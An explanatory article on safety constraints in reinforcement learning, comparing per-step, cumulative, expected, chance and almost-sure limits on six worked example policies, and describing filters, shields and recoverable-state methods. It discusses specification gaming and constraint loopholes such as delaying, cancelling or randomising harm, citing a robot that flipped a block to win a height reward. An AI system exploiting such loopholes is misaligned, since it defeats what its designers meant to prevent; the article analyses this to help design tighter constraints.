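# Pointwise, cumulative and trend-based safety constraints and the loopholes each permits

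## How safety costs are added up over time

A safety constraint in reinforcement learning limits the harm an agent may do while it pursues a reward. Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called the agent, by trial and error, and its uses range from walking robots to fine-tuning language models. The agent acts, receives a number, the reward, that scores the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that earned high scores. This process does not discourage harm that the reward leaves out, so designers often add a second number that measures harm and cap it.

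Applying a limit on harm requires choosing how to combine harm from different moments and runs into one number. Harm may occur a little at a time or all at once, and most runs may be harmless while a few are disastrous. Each way of adding up the harm lets some harmful behaviour through.

### Rewards, costs and the constrained Markov decision process

Imagine that a robot delivers parcels inside an office building. Time is divided into steps of, say, a few seconds. At each step, the robot's sensors detect the *state* of its surroundings (where it is, how full the battery is, who is in the corridor) and the robot takes an action. Its *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in every state. The robot receives reward for delivering a parcel and incurs *cost* for bumping into things. Cost is a number the designer assigns to the harm done at each step, perhaps 0 for no harm,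 1 for scraping the wall and 10 for running into a person. An *episode* is one run from start to end, here one delivery round, after which the total cost usually resets to zero.

Subtracting a fixed penalty for harm from the reward can still leave an agent unsafe. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of test environments for safe learning, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and the trips pay well enough, reckless driving is the best policy. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer instead picks an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure adjusts the fine until the car meets it. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019), the paper on the same environments, adds that nobody can work out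 beforehand which penalty will produce which level of safety. An agent may learn nothing at all if the penalty is too severe, and it will be unsafe if the penalty is too small.

The standard model for this arrangement is the *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In its simplest form, the problem is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

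$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\Big] \le d,$$

where $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps in an episode, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over everything that chance can bring when the agent follows $\pi$, and $d$ is the limit. A limit on a total, like this one, is a *budget*. With several kinds of harm there are several costs, each with its own limit, and many versions shrink later rewards and costs by a discount factor. The policies that satisfy every limit make up the *feasible set*, and the solution is the best-rewarded policy in that set.

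*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) traces the model to Eitan Altman's 1999 work and takes from it the result that the best policy may have to randomise. Suppose the robot's budget is an average cost of 10 per round. Its fast route, through a busy corridor, has an average cost of 15, and its slow back route has an average cost of 5. Choosing the route by a fair coin toss before each round brings the expected cost to exactly 10, although about half the rounds then use the route that averages 15.

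Kushwaha and colleagues also set out the usual method of solving the problem, which is a formal version of OpenAI's adjustable fine. The agent trains on a penalised reward, $r_t - \lambda c_t$, where $\lambda$ is the fine per unit of cost. After each round of training the procedure updates the fine by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \alpha\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big),$$

where $J_c(\pi)$ is the left-hand side of the constraint, the expected total cost, and $\alpha$ is a small step size. The fine rises while the figure exceeds the limit and falls while there is slack, though never below zero. All the pressure against harm therefore runs through the one figure that the designer chose to limit. Any rearrangement of harm that leaves this figure unchanged costs the agent nothing.

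### Three choices inside every limit

The instruction "Keep the bumping below 10" doesn't specify how to combine costs over time, how to combine them across random outcomes, or when the limit starts to apply.

A *pointwise constraint* limits the cost of every step, so that $c_t \le d$ for all $t$. A *cumulative constraint* limits the sum over an episode, so that $\sum_t c_t \le d$. A *trend constraint* limits how harm changes, whatever its level, for instance by requiring that $c_{t+1} \le c_t$. Some hazards clearly suit one of these types. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) gives the example of an electric car that has to reach a charging station, which suits a cumulative constraint because only the total energy used matters. Torque on a robot arm suits a pointwise constraint because, as Kushwaha and colleagues note, exceeding an actuator's limit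 even once can ruin the hardware, and gentle handling afterwards doesn't repair it.

*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) uses simulated driving and combines a budget on the expected total cost with a limit on each action. A policy can satisfy the budget and still produce short bursts of unsafe behaviour, and on a road a single bad manoeuvre can cause a crash. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction when measuring violations. It adds up the amount by which each step exceeds its limit, counting steps under the limit as zero. With a limit of 2 per step, costs of 4 and then 0 have the same total as two steps at the limit, but this measure records an excess of 2.

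The same policy can produce different episodes by chance, so a safety constraint must also specify how it treats that variation. An *expected constraint* has to hold on average, while an *almost-sure constraint* has to hold with probability one, so in every episode that can occur. Other constraints fall between these and limit the worst fraction of episodes, mainly through *CVaR* (conditional value at risk), the average cost of, for example, the worst 10%. There are also *chance constraints*, which cap the probability that an episode breaks a rule. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) gives the usual reason for abandoning the plain average, which is that a policy with a small expected cost can still have a non-negligible probability of unsafe episodes.

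In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) stress that a cap on expected total cost is not equivalent to a cap on the probability of leaving the safe region during an episode. Suppose the delivery robot receives a cost of 1 for each step it spends in an off-limits room. One policy enters the room for a single step in every round, while another enters in only one round of ten but stays for ten steps. Both have an expected cost of 1 per round, but the probability of an intrusion is 100% for the first policy and 10% for the second. The probability of at least one unsafe step can never exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so capping the expected number at 0.05 guarantees intrusions in at most 5% of rounds. However, the cap also excludes some policies that meet this 5% limit, such as one that intrudes in only 2% of rounds but stays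 for ten steps each time.

A limit on every step may still apply to the step's average cost, not its actual cost. Zuo and colleagues set their threshold on the *mean* cost of each decision, so one unlucky outcome of a permitted action does not count as a violation.

Safety constraints also differ in when they apply. A policy that meets its constraint at the end of training may have broken it thousands of times along the way. OpenAI's announcement describes a factory robot arm that flails at random when it starts training and could hit anyone nearby. If the training takes place in a simulator, this hurts nobody, and a constraint on the finished policy may be enough. Ray and colleagues expected training to move into the real world as simulators fell short, so they describe constrained reinforcement learning as usually meant to satisfy its limits throughout training as well as in later use.

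Mestres and colleagues observe that most methods for constrained training do not guarantee that the constraint is met during learning. Under their method, if the first policy is safe, every intermediate policy stays within a margin of the constraint with high probability. The margin shrinks as the agent collects more practice runs for each update, down to a floor that depends on the bias in its estimates. The guarantee covers each policy's average safety cost or its probability of failure, so a single practice run can still go wrong under a policy that meets the limit. Zuo and colleagues accept violations during learning and bound their sum, which in the worst case grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. Four times as many episodes therefore allow about twice the total excess, and the average excess per episode falls.

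### What a loophole is

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects around 60 cases of agents that satisfied the literal specification of their task but not its intent. In one case, researchers wanted a robot to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, but the robot flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues blamed the specification rather than the learning algorithm, which had worked as designed.

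A loophole in a safety constraint is a policy that satisfies the constraint while doing harm that the constraint's author meant to exclude. An agent can exploit one without any intention to deceive. The solution of a CMDP is by definition the policy with the highest reward among those that satisfy the constraints, so if a harmful policy satisfies them and earns more than the harmless ones, a good enough optimiser will find it. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a strong algorithm may find an intricate solution that a weaker one would have missed, and that the weaker one would have stayed closer to what the designer intended. A constraint that has worked with a mediocre agent may therefore fail with a better one.

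Ray and colleagues discuss a related objection to using constraints at all, which is that designers make mistakes in cost functions too, so constraints merely move the problem of specifying what people want. They reply that methods for learning rewards from human judgements also work for costs, and that a learned "do not strike a human" cost is likely to carry over from one task to the next. That may be right, but it concerns only the cost assigned at each step. Even if the robot's cost function rated every bump perfectly, a limit on the sum, average or trend of those costs could still permit behaviour it was meant to prevent.

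Three loopholes of this second sort recur. *Delay* moves harm to a time that the constraint counts little or not at all, as when the robot makes all its rough manoeuvres just after the round ends. *Cancellation* offsets harm at one time, or in one case, with good behaviour in another. *Front-loading* does harm early, when the constraint permits it or when it makes later behaviour look like an improvement.

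### Six policies over ten steps

We can test every kind of constraint on the same six imaginary policies, each of which runs for an episode of ten steps. We assume that each policy earns more reward than a harmless one would, so only the constraint can prevent the harm.

| Policy | Cost at steps 1 to 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 10 |
| Spike | 0, 0, 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 10 |
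| Early | 5, 3, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 10 |
| Late | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 3, 5 | 10 |
| Credit | 10, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, −8 | 2 |
| Lottery | nine episodes in ten: 0 throughout; one in ten: 10 at every step | 0 or 100, mean 10 |

For the delivery robot, Steady is a wall scrape at every step and Spike is one collision with a person. Early and Late contain the same costs in reverse order, so a rule can treat them differently only if it depends on when harm happens. Lottery has a mean total of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. Its mean cost at each step is 1, the same as Steady's, although no episode of Lottery resembles an episode of Steady.

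Credit is the exception in the last column. It begins with a collision that costs 10 and ends with a useful act, such as clearing a box from a fire exit, to which the designer has assigned a cost of −8. Its total is therefore 10 − 8 = 2, but the person in the corridor still suffers the full 10 units of harm. Counting only harm, all six policies average ten units per episode.

### Seven formulations

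In 2019 OpenAI wrote that researchers had reached no universal consensus on the right formalism for learning safely. The field has since largely settled on the CMDP, which Kushwaha and colleagues call the prevalent formalism of recent years. Researchers agree much less on which constraint to use in it, and *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common versions. The formulas here omit the discount factors that the survey attaches to three of them.

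| Formulation | Condition |
|---|---|
| Expected cumulative | $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t c_t] \le d$ |
| State constraint | expected number of steps in unsafe states $\le d$ |
| Joint chance constraint | probability of ever entering an unsafe state $\le d$ |
| Expected instantaneous | $\mathbb{E}[c_t] \le d_t$ at every step |
| Almost-sure cumulative | $\sum_t c_t \le d$ with probability 1 |
| Almost-sure instantaneous, fixed limit | $c_t \le d$ with probability 1 at every step |
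| Almost-sure instantaneous, varying limit | $c_t \le d_t$ with probability 1 at every step |

The seven formulations are related. In their survey, Wachi and colleagues prove, for example, that a limit on a total can be rewritten as a series of limits on single steps. The formulations still allow different policies, however. Wachi and colleagues write that the almost-sure versions are usually safer but earn less reward, and that the choice should depend on how much safety the application needs.

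The list is also incomplete. It omits limits on the worst fraction of episodes and on the trend of harm, and the survey sets aside several other ideas, including limits on variance and rules written in formal logic. Kushwaha and colleagues divide the field differently. They treat the expected total as the default and also name instantaneous limits, failure probabilities, risk measures such as CVaR, a multi-objective view and temporal logic. The meaning of "cost" varies too. Wachi and colleagues restrict it to numbers between 0 and 1 and note that their proofs depend on its being positive, which rules out Credit. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez allow any real number, so Credit is possible under their definition.

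The choice of formula also tends to determine whether a method can guarantee safety during training. Wachi and colleagues tabulate methods for agents that learn by interacting with their environment. One of the 18 methods that limit the expected total has a theoretical guarantee of safety during training, compared with seven of the eight that set an almost-sure limit on every step with a fixed threshold. Yet at the time of the survey, the widely used open-source libraries mostly implemented methods for the two cumulative versions, expected and almost-sure. A developer who started from ready-made code would usually have ended up with a limit on a total, whether or not the hazard accumulates.

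*HASARD* (2025), a benchmark of vision-based tasks, encounters the same ambiguity in testing. In one task, the agent collects weapons and has a limited carrying capacity. Under the "soft" setting, the agent may exceed that capacity within a cost budget, but doing so slows it down. Under the "hard" setting, an agent that exceeds the capacity drops everything and has to start collecting again. A standard learning algorithm that received no cost signal learned to avoid the heavier weapons in the hard setting and earned returns close to those in the soft setting.

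## Constraints on every single step

In its strict, almost-sure form, a pointwise constraint requires

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\big[c_t \le d\big] = 1 \quad \text{for every step } t,$$

where $\mathbb{P}_{\pi}$ is the probability under the policy $\pi$. The limit can also vary from step to step, and Wachi and colleagues give the example of a speed limit that changes along a road.

A weaker version limits only the average cost of each step:

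$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[c_t\big] \le d_t \quad \text{for every step } t.$$

This average is taken across episodes at each step, so harmless episodes can offset harmful ones. With a cap of 2 per step, Lottery passes because its mean cost is 1 at every step. It would still pass if its bad episodes had a cost of 20 at every step. Under the almost-sure version, Lottery fails at the first step of its first bad episode.

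Random timing is another loophole in the expected version. Spike fails because its collision always comes at step 5, which gives that step a mean cost of 10. If the robot instead picks the step of the collision at random, the mean cost of each step is one tenth of 10, or 1, and the policy passes even though every episode contains a collision.

### Training against the highest cost

Per-step limits can be built into training, but an episode of a thousand steps then has a thousand limits, and the computation needed to handle them grows almost with the cube of the episode's length. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, replace them with one limit on the expected value of the highest cost at any step in the episode.

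Standard training methods work with sums, so the algorithm has to express this maximum as a sum. It stores the highest cost so far, $M_t$, as part of the state, and after the first step it charges the agent only for increases:

$$D_t = \max(c_t - M_t,\ 0).$$

Late has costs of 1, 1, 3 and 5 in its last four steps. The charges for these steps are 1, 0, 2 and 2, which add up to 5, the highest cost. Early is charged 5 at its first step and nothing afterwards, so its total is also 5. Training then proceeds by small updates. Each update looks for the highest-reward policy that is close to the current one and whose estimated highest cost, plus a margin for estimation error, stays within the limit. If no such policy exists, the update only tries to reduce the cost.

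A limit on the expected maximum catches the randomly timed collision, whose maximum is 10 in every episode, but not Lottery, whose maximum is 10 in one episode out of ten and 0 in the rest, for an average of 1. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds only in expectation and that violations remain possible in deployment. In their experiments with simulated robots, they set the limit to 0, which in principle removes this problem because nonnegative costs can average zero only if they are all zero. Their trained policies came close to zero cost, but rival methods with the same limit did not. A follow-up, *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024), aims for per-step constraints that hold with high probability.

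### Filters that correct each action

Another approach leaves the policy alone and corrects its actions. A filter sits between the policy and the motors. At each step the policy proposes an action, and the filter works out which actions are safe in the present state $s$. It lets a safe proposal through and replaces an unsafe one with the nearest safe action. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, write this as

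$$u^{*} = \arg\min_{u}\ \lVert u - \pi(s)\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad u \in K(s),$$

where $\pi(s)$ is the proposed action and $K(s)$ is the set of safe ones. If the delivery robot proposes to approach a person at 1.5 m/s and only speeds up to 0.4 m/s are safe at that distance, the motors receive 0.4.

The filter is only as good as its prediction of which actions are safe. Many designs learn this prediction from data. Some redraw actions from the policy until one passes, which is slow, while others calculate the nearest safe action from a linear approximation of the predicted cost. Zhao and colleagues report that all of these designs let violations through when the learned predictor is wrong. In their tests, a filter using the linear approximation failed to reduce violations during training, which they attribute to the strongly nonlinear motion of the simulated robots.

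### Braking too late

Even a perfect prediction of the next step's cost isn't enough to prevent a violation. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, 30 m from a wall, and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s². A collision costs 10 and everything else costs 0. A car at speed $v$ that brakes at a constant rate $b$ needs a distance of $v^2/2b$ to stop, which here is 400/10 = 40 m. The car hasn't violated the constraint yet, but it can no longer avoid doing so. If it brakes as hard as it can from now on, it will hit the wall in two seconds at 10 m/s. With steps of a tenth of a second, about twenty more steps will pass at zero cost before the collision. The car needed to start braking half a second ago, when it was 40 m from the wall, but a limit on that step's cost didn't require it to, because the step cost nothing either way.

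Rewards often encourage controllers to delay preventive action. In *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) simulated a car that received more reward the less it braked. The only constraint on its controller's plans was that the car must not collide within the next $n$ steps, each lasting 0.1 seconds. When $n$ was small, the car crashed from some starting points where prompt braking would have prevented the crash. The constraint also allowed states from which a crash was already unavoidable. Both errors had almost disappeared at $n = 10$.

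How far ahead a check must look depends on the car's speed and brakes. A check that looks one second ahead would still pass the car in our example, because under full braking the car travels 17.5 m in that second and the wall is 30 m away.

### Staying where a safe continuation exists

The standard reply is to demand more of the agent than a harmless present. It must stay in states from which at least one policy can meet the limit at every later step. We can call these states *recoverable*; Yang and colleagues call the set of them the maximum endlessly feasible region. For a car at distance $x$ from a wall, *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) gives the condition in its own braking task, which in the present notation is

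$$v^2 \le 2bx.$$

In our example the left side is 400 and the right side is 300, so the car is already outside the set.

This is still a pointwise constraint, but it now applies to the distance left after a full stop. Looking one step ahead is enough, because every recoverable state has at least one action that leads to another recoverable state. With this rule, Yang and colleagues' controller avoided a crash from every state where one was avoidable.

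A larger margin is also safe, but it reduces performance. In another test, a control barrier function, a related tool that limits how fast the margin may shrink, was set to require ten times the true stopping distance. The car slowed down immediately, whereas a margin equal to the stopping distance let it hold its speed for a while.

A *shield* enforces such a rule with a mathematical proof behind it. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, describe a train that must stop before a point $e$ on the track. Every $T$ seconds at most, a learned controller chooses between braking at rate $B$ and accelerating at rate $A$. The shield permits acceleration only if

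$$p + vT + \tfrac{1}{2}AT^2 + \frac{(v+AT)^2}{2B} \le e,$$

where $p$ is the train's position. The terms after $p$ give the distance covered while accelerating for one interval, followed by the distance needed to stop from the higher speed. At 20 m/s, with $T$ at one second and both rates at 1 m/s², these come to about 241 m. If less track remains, the shield overrides the controller and brakes. One can prove from the equations of motion that a train which starts with enough room to stop will never pass $e$, whatever the learned controller proposes.

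The proof depends on the model. If the designers are unsure how well the brakes work, they have to assume the worst, and the train becomes overcautious. Feng and colleagues therefore let the shield loosen as the train measures its own acceleration. If the designers can initially guarantee only 0.7 m/s² of braking, the shield must allow 286 m for the train to stop from 20 m/s. Once measurements raise the guaranteed figure to 0.93 m/s², it needs to allow only 215 m. Because the measurements are noisy, the guarantee becomes probabilistic. The framework also requires that a state the shield has counted as safe never becomes unsafe as knowledge improves.

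### Learning which states are recoverable

Trains and cars on a straight line have a formula for the stopping distance, but most robots don't. Computing the recoverable states exactly requires solving an equation over a grid of all possible states. Yang and colleagues note that the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Neural networks can approximate the set of recoverable states, but often without a formal guarantee.

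Yun and colleagues avoid computing the whole set. They start with a small region where a simple controller provably keeps the system safe forever, then train a *backup policy* to bring the system into this region from elsewhere. The policy learns from a *safe-arrival value*, which equals $\beta^N$ if the system reaches the region safely in $N$ steps and 0 if it doesn't, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1. If $\beta$ is 0.9, the value is 0.73 for arriving in 3 steps and 0.35 for arriving in 10, so training favours arriving safely and quickly.

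The learned backup policy needs no general safety proof because the system simulates, at every step, what would happen if that policy took over. A state counts as recoverable if the simulated backup reaches the safe region in time without breaking a constraint, and a filter allows only actions that lead to recoverable states. A poor backup policy therefore makes the set of recoverable states smaller but does not make the system unsafe.

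They tested the method on a simulated vehicle that had to follow a winding path while staying in its lane, even where the path left the lane. The vehicle never left the safe set in 10,000 episodes. A method with an adjustable penalty on total cost was safe in 30% of episodes, and constrained policy optimization, which limits the expected total cost, was safe in 64%. Both of these methods are designed to keep total cost within a limit on average, so part of the gap reflects the kind of constraint rather than the quality of the algorithm. A large fixed penalty also kept every episode safe, but with about twice the sideways tracking error (1.11 m against 0.53 m).

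A second test shows how much the policy can come to depend on its filter. A simulated quadrotor had to follow a loop that rose half a metre above a ceiling it was not allowed to cross. The policy trained with the filter was 100% safe, but safety fell to 0% when Yun and colleagues removed the filter after training. When they added the filter only after training, every flight was safe but tracking was 41–45% worse.

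The guarantee requires either a deterministic model of how the system moves or a simulator that the method can use to calculate the effect of small changes in action. Zhao and colleagues describe this limitation as fundamental because, without prior knowledge of the dynamics, no method can guarantee that an agent will satisfy a hard limit on every step during training. For example, an agent that has to learn its stopping distance by trial may crash while doing so.

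A method without a model can still learn an early warning. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, train a network to estimate the risk

$$F(s) = h(s) + \gamma\,\big(1-h(s)\big)\,\mathbb{E}\big[F(s')\big],$$

where $h(s)$ is a score between 0 and 1 for how badly the present state violates the constraints, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1. If $h$ is simply 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and nothing is left to chance, $F$ equals $\gamma^N$, with $N$ the number of steps until the first violation. It is zero only if the policy never violates a constraint from that state onwards. For the car that will hit the wall in twenty steps, with $\gamma = 0.99$, the risk is already 0.82 while the cost is still 0. Training can therefore discourage the approach as well as the crash.

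On an emergency-braking task with 15 starting points, the policy trained in this way always stopped in time, and its task cost was on average 1% above the optimum. Three of the four rival methods failed from at least one starting point, and the fourth was safe but 39% above the optimum. The learned boundary closely followed the true one except in regions the agent had rarely visited, where an unexpected situation would be most likely to put it. On four harder navigation and driving tasks, Hao and colleagues report violations in 0.3% to 4.9% of episodes, which is far below most of the alternatives but above the zero that an almost-sure constraint requires.

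### What a cap of 2 lets through

The six example policies give these results under a cap of 2 per step:

| Policy | Highest cost in an episode | Almost-sure cap | Expected cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1 | passes | passes |
| Spike | 10 | fails | fails |
| Early | 5 | fails | fails |
| Late | 5 | fails | fails |
| Credit | 10 | fails | fails |
| Lottery | 0 or 10 | fails | passes |

The almost-sure cap stops five of the six. Credit fails at its first step, and the good it does later doesn't offset this because the constraint never adds steps together. Early and Late get the same result, so doing harm sooner brings no advantage.

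This strictness suits immediate, irreversible harm, as with the torque limit on a robot arm. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a robot that may let go of a glass only when the glass is on a stable surface. A per-step limit is also easy to apply during learning, since a supervisor can check each action without waiting for the episode to end or estimating an average over many episodes. Wachi and colleagues consider per-step limits easier to handle than limits on totals, both in theory and in practice. With a reliable model, protection can begin at the start of training, because the guarantee that Yun and colleagues prove holds for any task policy, including an untrained one.

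Steady is the only policy that satisfies the cap. It scrapes the wall at every step, and it would still satisfy the cap after a thousand steps, when its total cost would be 1,000, as much as a hundred collisions with a person. An agent can also split a forbidden harm into smaller, permitted ones. If the damage is divisible, five steps at a cost of 2 each do as much damage as the single step at a cost of 10 that the cap forbids.

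Lowering the cap doesn't solve this. With a cap of $d$ on each step, the total over $T$ steps can still reach $d \times T$. To keep the total within 10 over a thousand steps, the cap would have to be 0.01, which would forbid even one scrape of the wall. The designer could instead shrink the cap as costs accumulate, but that amounts to a budget on the total.

The two measures can rank methods differently. When Zhao and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, their method had the lowest cost per step of those they compared. But its total cost per episode was higher than for several of the others, because the robot took longer detours around the hazards and so needed more steps.

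## Constraints on total harm, on average and in every episode

A per-step cap lets an agent split a forbidden harm into smaller ones, but a budget for the whole episode limits their total. With a budget of 10, Steady has to stop after ten scrapes.

How strict the budget is depends on its treatment of chance. An expected budget limits the average total, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\sum_t c_t] \le d$, while an almost-sure budget limits the total of every episode, $\mathbb{P}_{\pi}[\sum_t c_t \le d] = 1$. Between them lies the chance constraint, which lets a fraction $\delta$ of episodes exceed the budget:

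$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} c_t \le d\Big] \ge 1-\delta.$$

With a budget of 10 and $\delta$ at 10%, the six example policies give these results:

| Policy | Total | Expected | Chance | Almost-sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10 | passes | passes | passes |
| Spike | 10 | passes | passes | passes |
| Early | 10 | passes | passes | passes |
| Late | 10 | passes | passes | passes |
| Credit | 2 | passes | passes | passes |
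| Lottery | 0 or 100 | passes | passes | fails |

The almost-sure budget rules out only Lottery, and the other two versions rule out nothing. If the budget is lowered to 5, Steady, Spike, Early and Late fail all three versions, while Credit, with a total of 2, still passes them all. Lottery now fails the expected version too, but it still passes the chance constraint, which limits how many episodes go over budget but not how far over they go.

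### Why the average total is the default

The expected version has the same form as the reward, which makes it easy to train against. Both are averages of sums, so for any fine $\lambda$ per unit of cost,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t (r_t - \lambda c_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big].$$

Wachi and colleagues give this property as a reason for the constraint's popularity. An algorithm that can maximise total reward can also maximise the penalised total on the left, so designers can reuse existing training methods and only have to find the right fine. Methods that do this are called *Lagrangian*, and the problem they solve is

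$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] - \lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] - d\Big).$$

If a policy meets the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so no fine can push the value below the policy's reward. If a policy exceeds the limit, a larger fine always lowers the value, so the policy cannot be the solution. In practice the algorithm raises and lowers $\lambda$ gradually, using the update rule for OpenAI's adjustable fine, rather than jumping between no fine and an infinite one.

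The expected total also depends on very little information about the policy. Let $n(s,a)$ be the average number of times per episode that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. The expected cost is then

$$\sum_{s,a} n(s,a)\, c(s,a),$$

and the expected reward has the same form. If the designers know how the environment behaves, they can therefore solve the whole problem by linear programming, a standard and efficient technique, as *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* points out. But the averages that make the problem easy to solve leave out when the harm happens and how it falls across episodes.

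Chen and Paternain (2024) object in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning* that such a limit can allow violations in every episode, as long as the amount of violation stays below the threshold. They consider it generally unsuitable for applications where no violations are expected.

The adjustable fine has practical weaknesses too. In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) write that such methods scale well to large neural networks but often correct violations late. The fine rises only after the measured cost has exceeded the limit. In *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) point out that every change in the fine also changes the reward the agent is learning to predict, so its estimates of future value keep shifting.

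### The left-right example

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) uses a tiny problem to show how the two kinds of budget differ. The agent repeatedly chooses between left and right. Going left earns one unit of reward, does one unit of damage and returns the agent to the same spot. Going right ends the episode.

Suppose the limit on expected damage is 5. A *stationary* policy, one that looks only at the present state, always faces the same situation here, so it can only choose a fixed probability $p$ of going left. If $N$ is the number of times the agent goes left before it stops, then

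$$\mathbb{P}[N \ge k] = p^k \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}[N] = \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Since reward and damage are equal, the best stationary policy uses the whole allowance. Setting $p/(1-p) = 5$ gives $p = 5/6$. One episode in six then ends immediately with no damage. About a third of episodes exceed 5 units of damage ($(5/6)^6 \approx 0.33$), and about 2.6% reach 20 or more ($(5/6)^{20} \approx 0.026$).

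An agent that has already gone left six times is in the same position as at the start, so on average it will go left five more times. Episodes with more than 5 units of damage therefore average 11 units. They make up a third of all episodes and account for almost three quarters of all the damage.

With an almost-sure budget of 5, the best policy goes left exactly five times and then right. Every episode has 5 units of damage, all of it at the start, and 5 units of reward. In this example, the guarantee does not lower the average reward. The expected constraint also permits this policy but gives the agent no reason to prefer it to going left with probability 5/6, or to going left 50 times in one episode out of ten.

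Harm can also be concentrated in a few episodes without any randomness in the environment, if the starting point varies. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) trained agents to balance a simulated double pendulum in a task where avoiding harm meant giving up performance. Agents trained with two standard methods that limit average harm learned to put performance first from some starting positions and safety first from others. Average harm stayed within the limit, but harm varied widely between episodes. In such a case, the starting position predicts which episodes will be harmful. A delivery robot with the same kind of limit could reliably cause too much harm on rounds that start on a crowded floor and make up for it on the quiet ones.

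The same gap matters for agents that handle separate requests, each with its own budget. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) notes that a limit on expected cost doesn't directly express the requirement that each request stay within its budget.

### Limiting how often an episode goes over budget

A chance constraint directly limits how often an episode's total harm exceeds a budget, but it is much harder to work with than a constraint on the average. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) proves that the probability of exceeding the budget, unlike an expected total, doesn't split into separate contributions from each stage.

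For example, suppose an episode has two stages, each of which causes 6 units of harm with probability one half and otherwise none. The expected total is 6 however the stages are related. But the probability of exceeding a limit of 10 depends on how they are related, so it cannot be calculated from each stage separately. It is 25% if the stages are independent, 50% if they always cause harm together, and zero if they never cause harm in the same episode.

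The solution is to keep track of how much of the budget remains. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* defines $q(s,b,t)$ as the probability that an episode will exceed its budget if it is in state $s$ at step $t$ with $b$ left to spend. Leaving out discounting, this probability satisfies

$$q(s,b,t) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; q\big(s',\, b - c(s,a),\, t+1\big),$$

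where $a$ is the action the policy takes and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$. At the end, $q$ is 1 if the budget has gone negative and 0 otherwise, and the calculation works backwards from there. To keep the table finite, the method rounds the budget down and the costs up, so that rounding errors make the test stricter. If it has to estimate the transition probabilities from data, it uses the worst ones that the data leave plausible.

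The paper also proves that this method learns a good policy from close to the fewest samples possible. The number of samples needed to estimate reward grows at the same rate as in an ordinary constrained problem. However, this result assumes that the designer already has a solver for the planning problem, which may take a long time to run.

Chen and Paternain explain why researchers often train on an expected total even when they want to constrain the probability that a whole episode stays safe. That outcome is a single yes or no at the end, which makes a noisy training signal, while a sum gives the agent feedback at every step. Their compromise gives credit for a step only if that step and the $N$ before it were all safe. With $N = 0$ this is the ordinary cumulative constraint, and when $N$ covers the whole episode it is the constraint on probability. A larger $N$ brings training closer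 to the constraint on probability but makes the signal noisier.

A chance constraint can also fail if the estimated probabilities are wrong. *Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Home Energy Management* (2026) deals with homes that charge electric vehicles, where driving and charging habits can differ from past data. Its constraint requires the probability of exceeding the budget to stay below the threshold for every distribution within a set distance of the estimated one. The guarantee holds if the true distribution lies within that distance.

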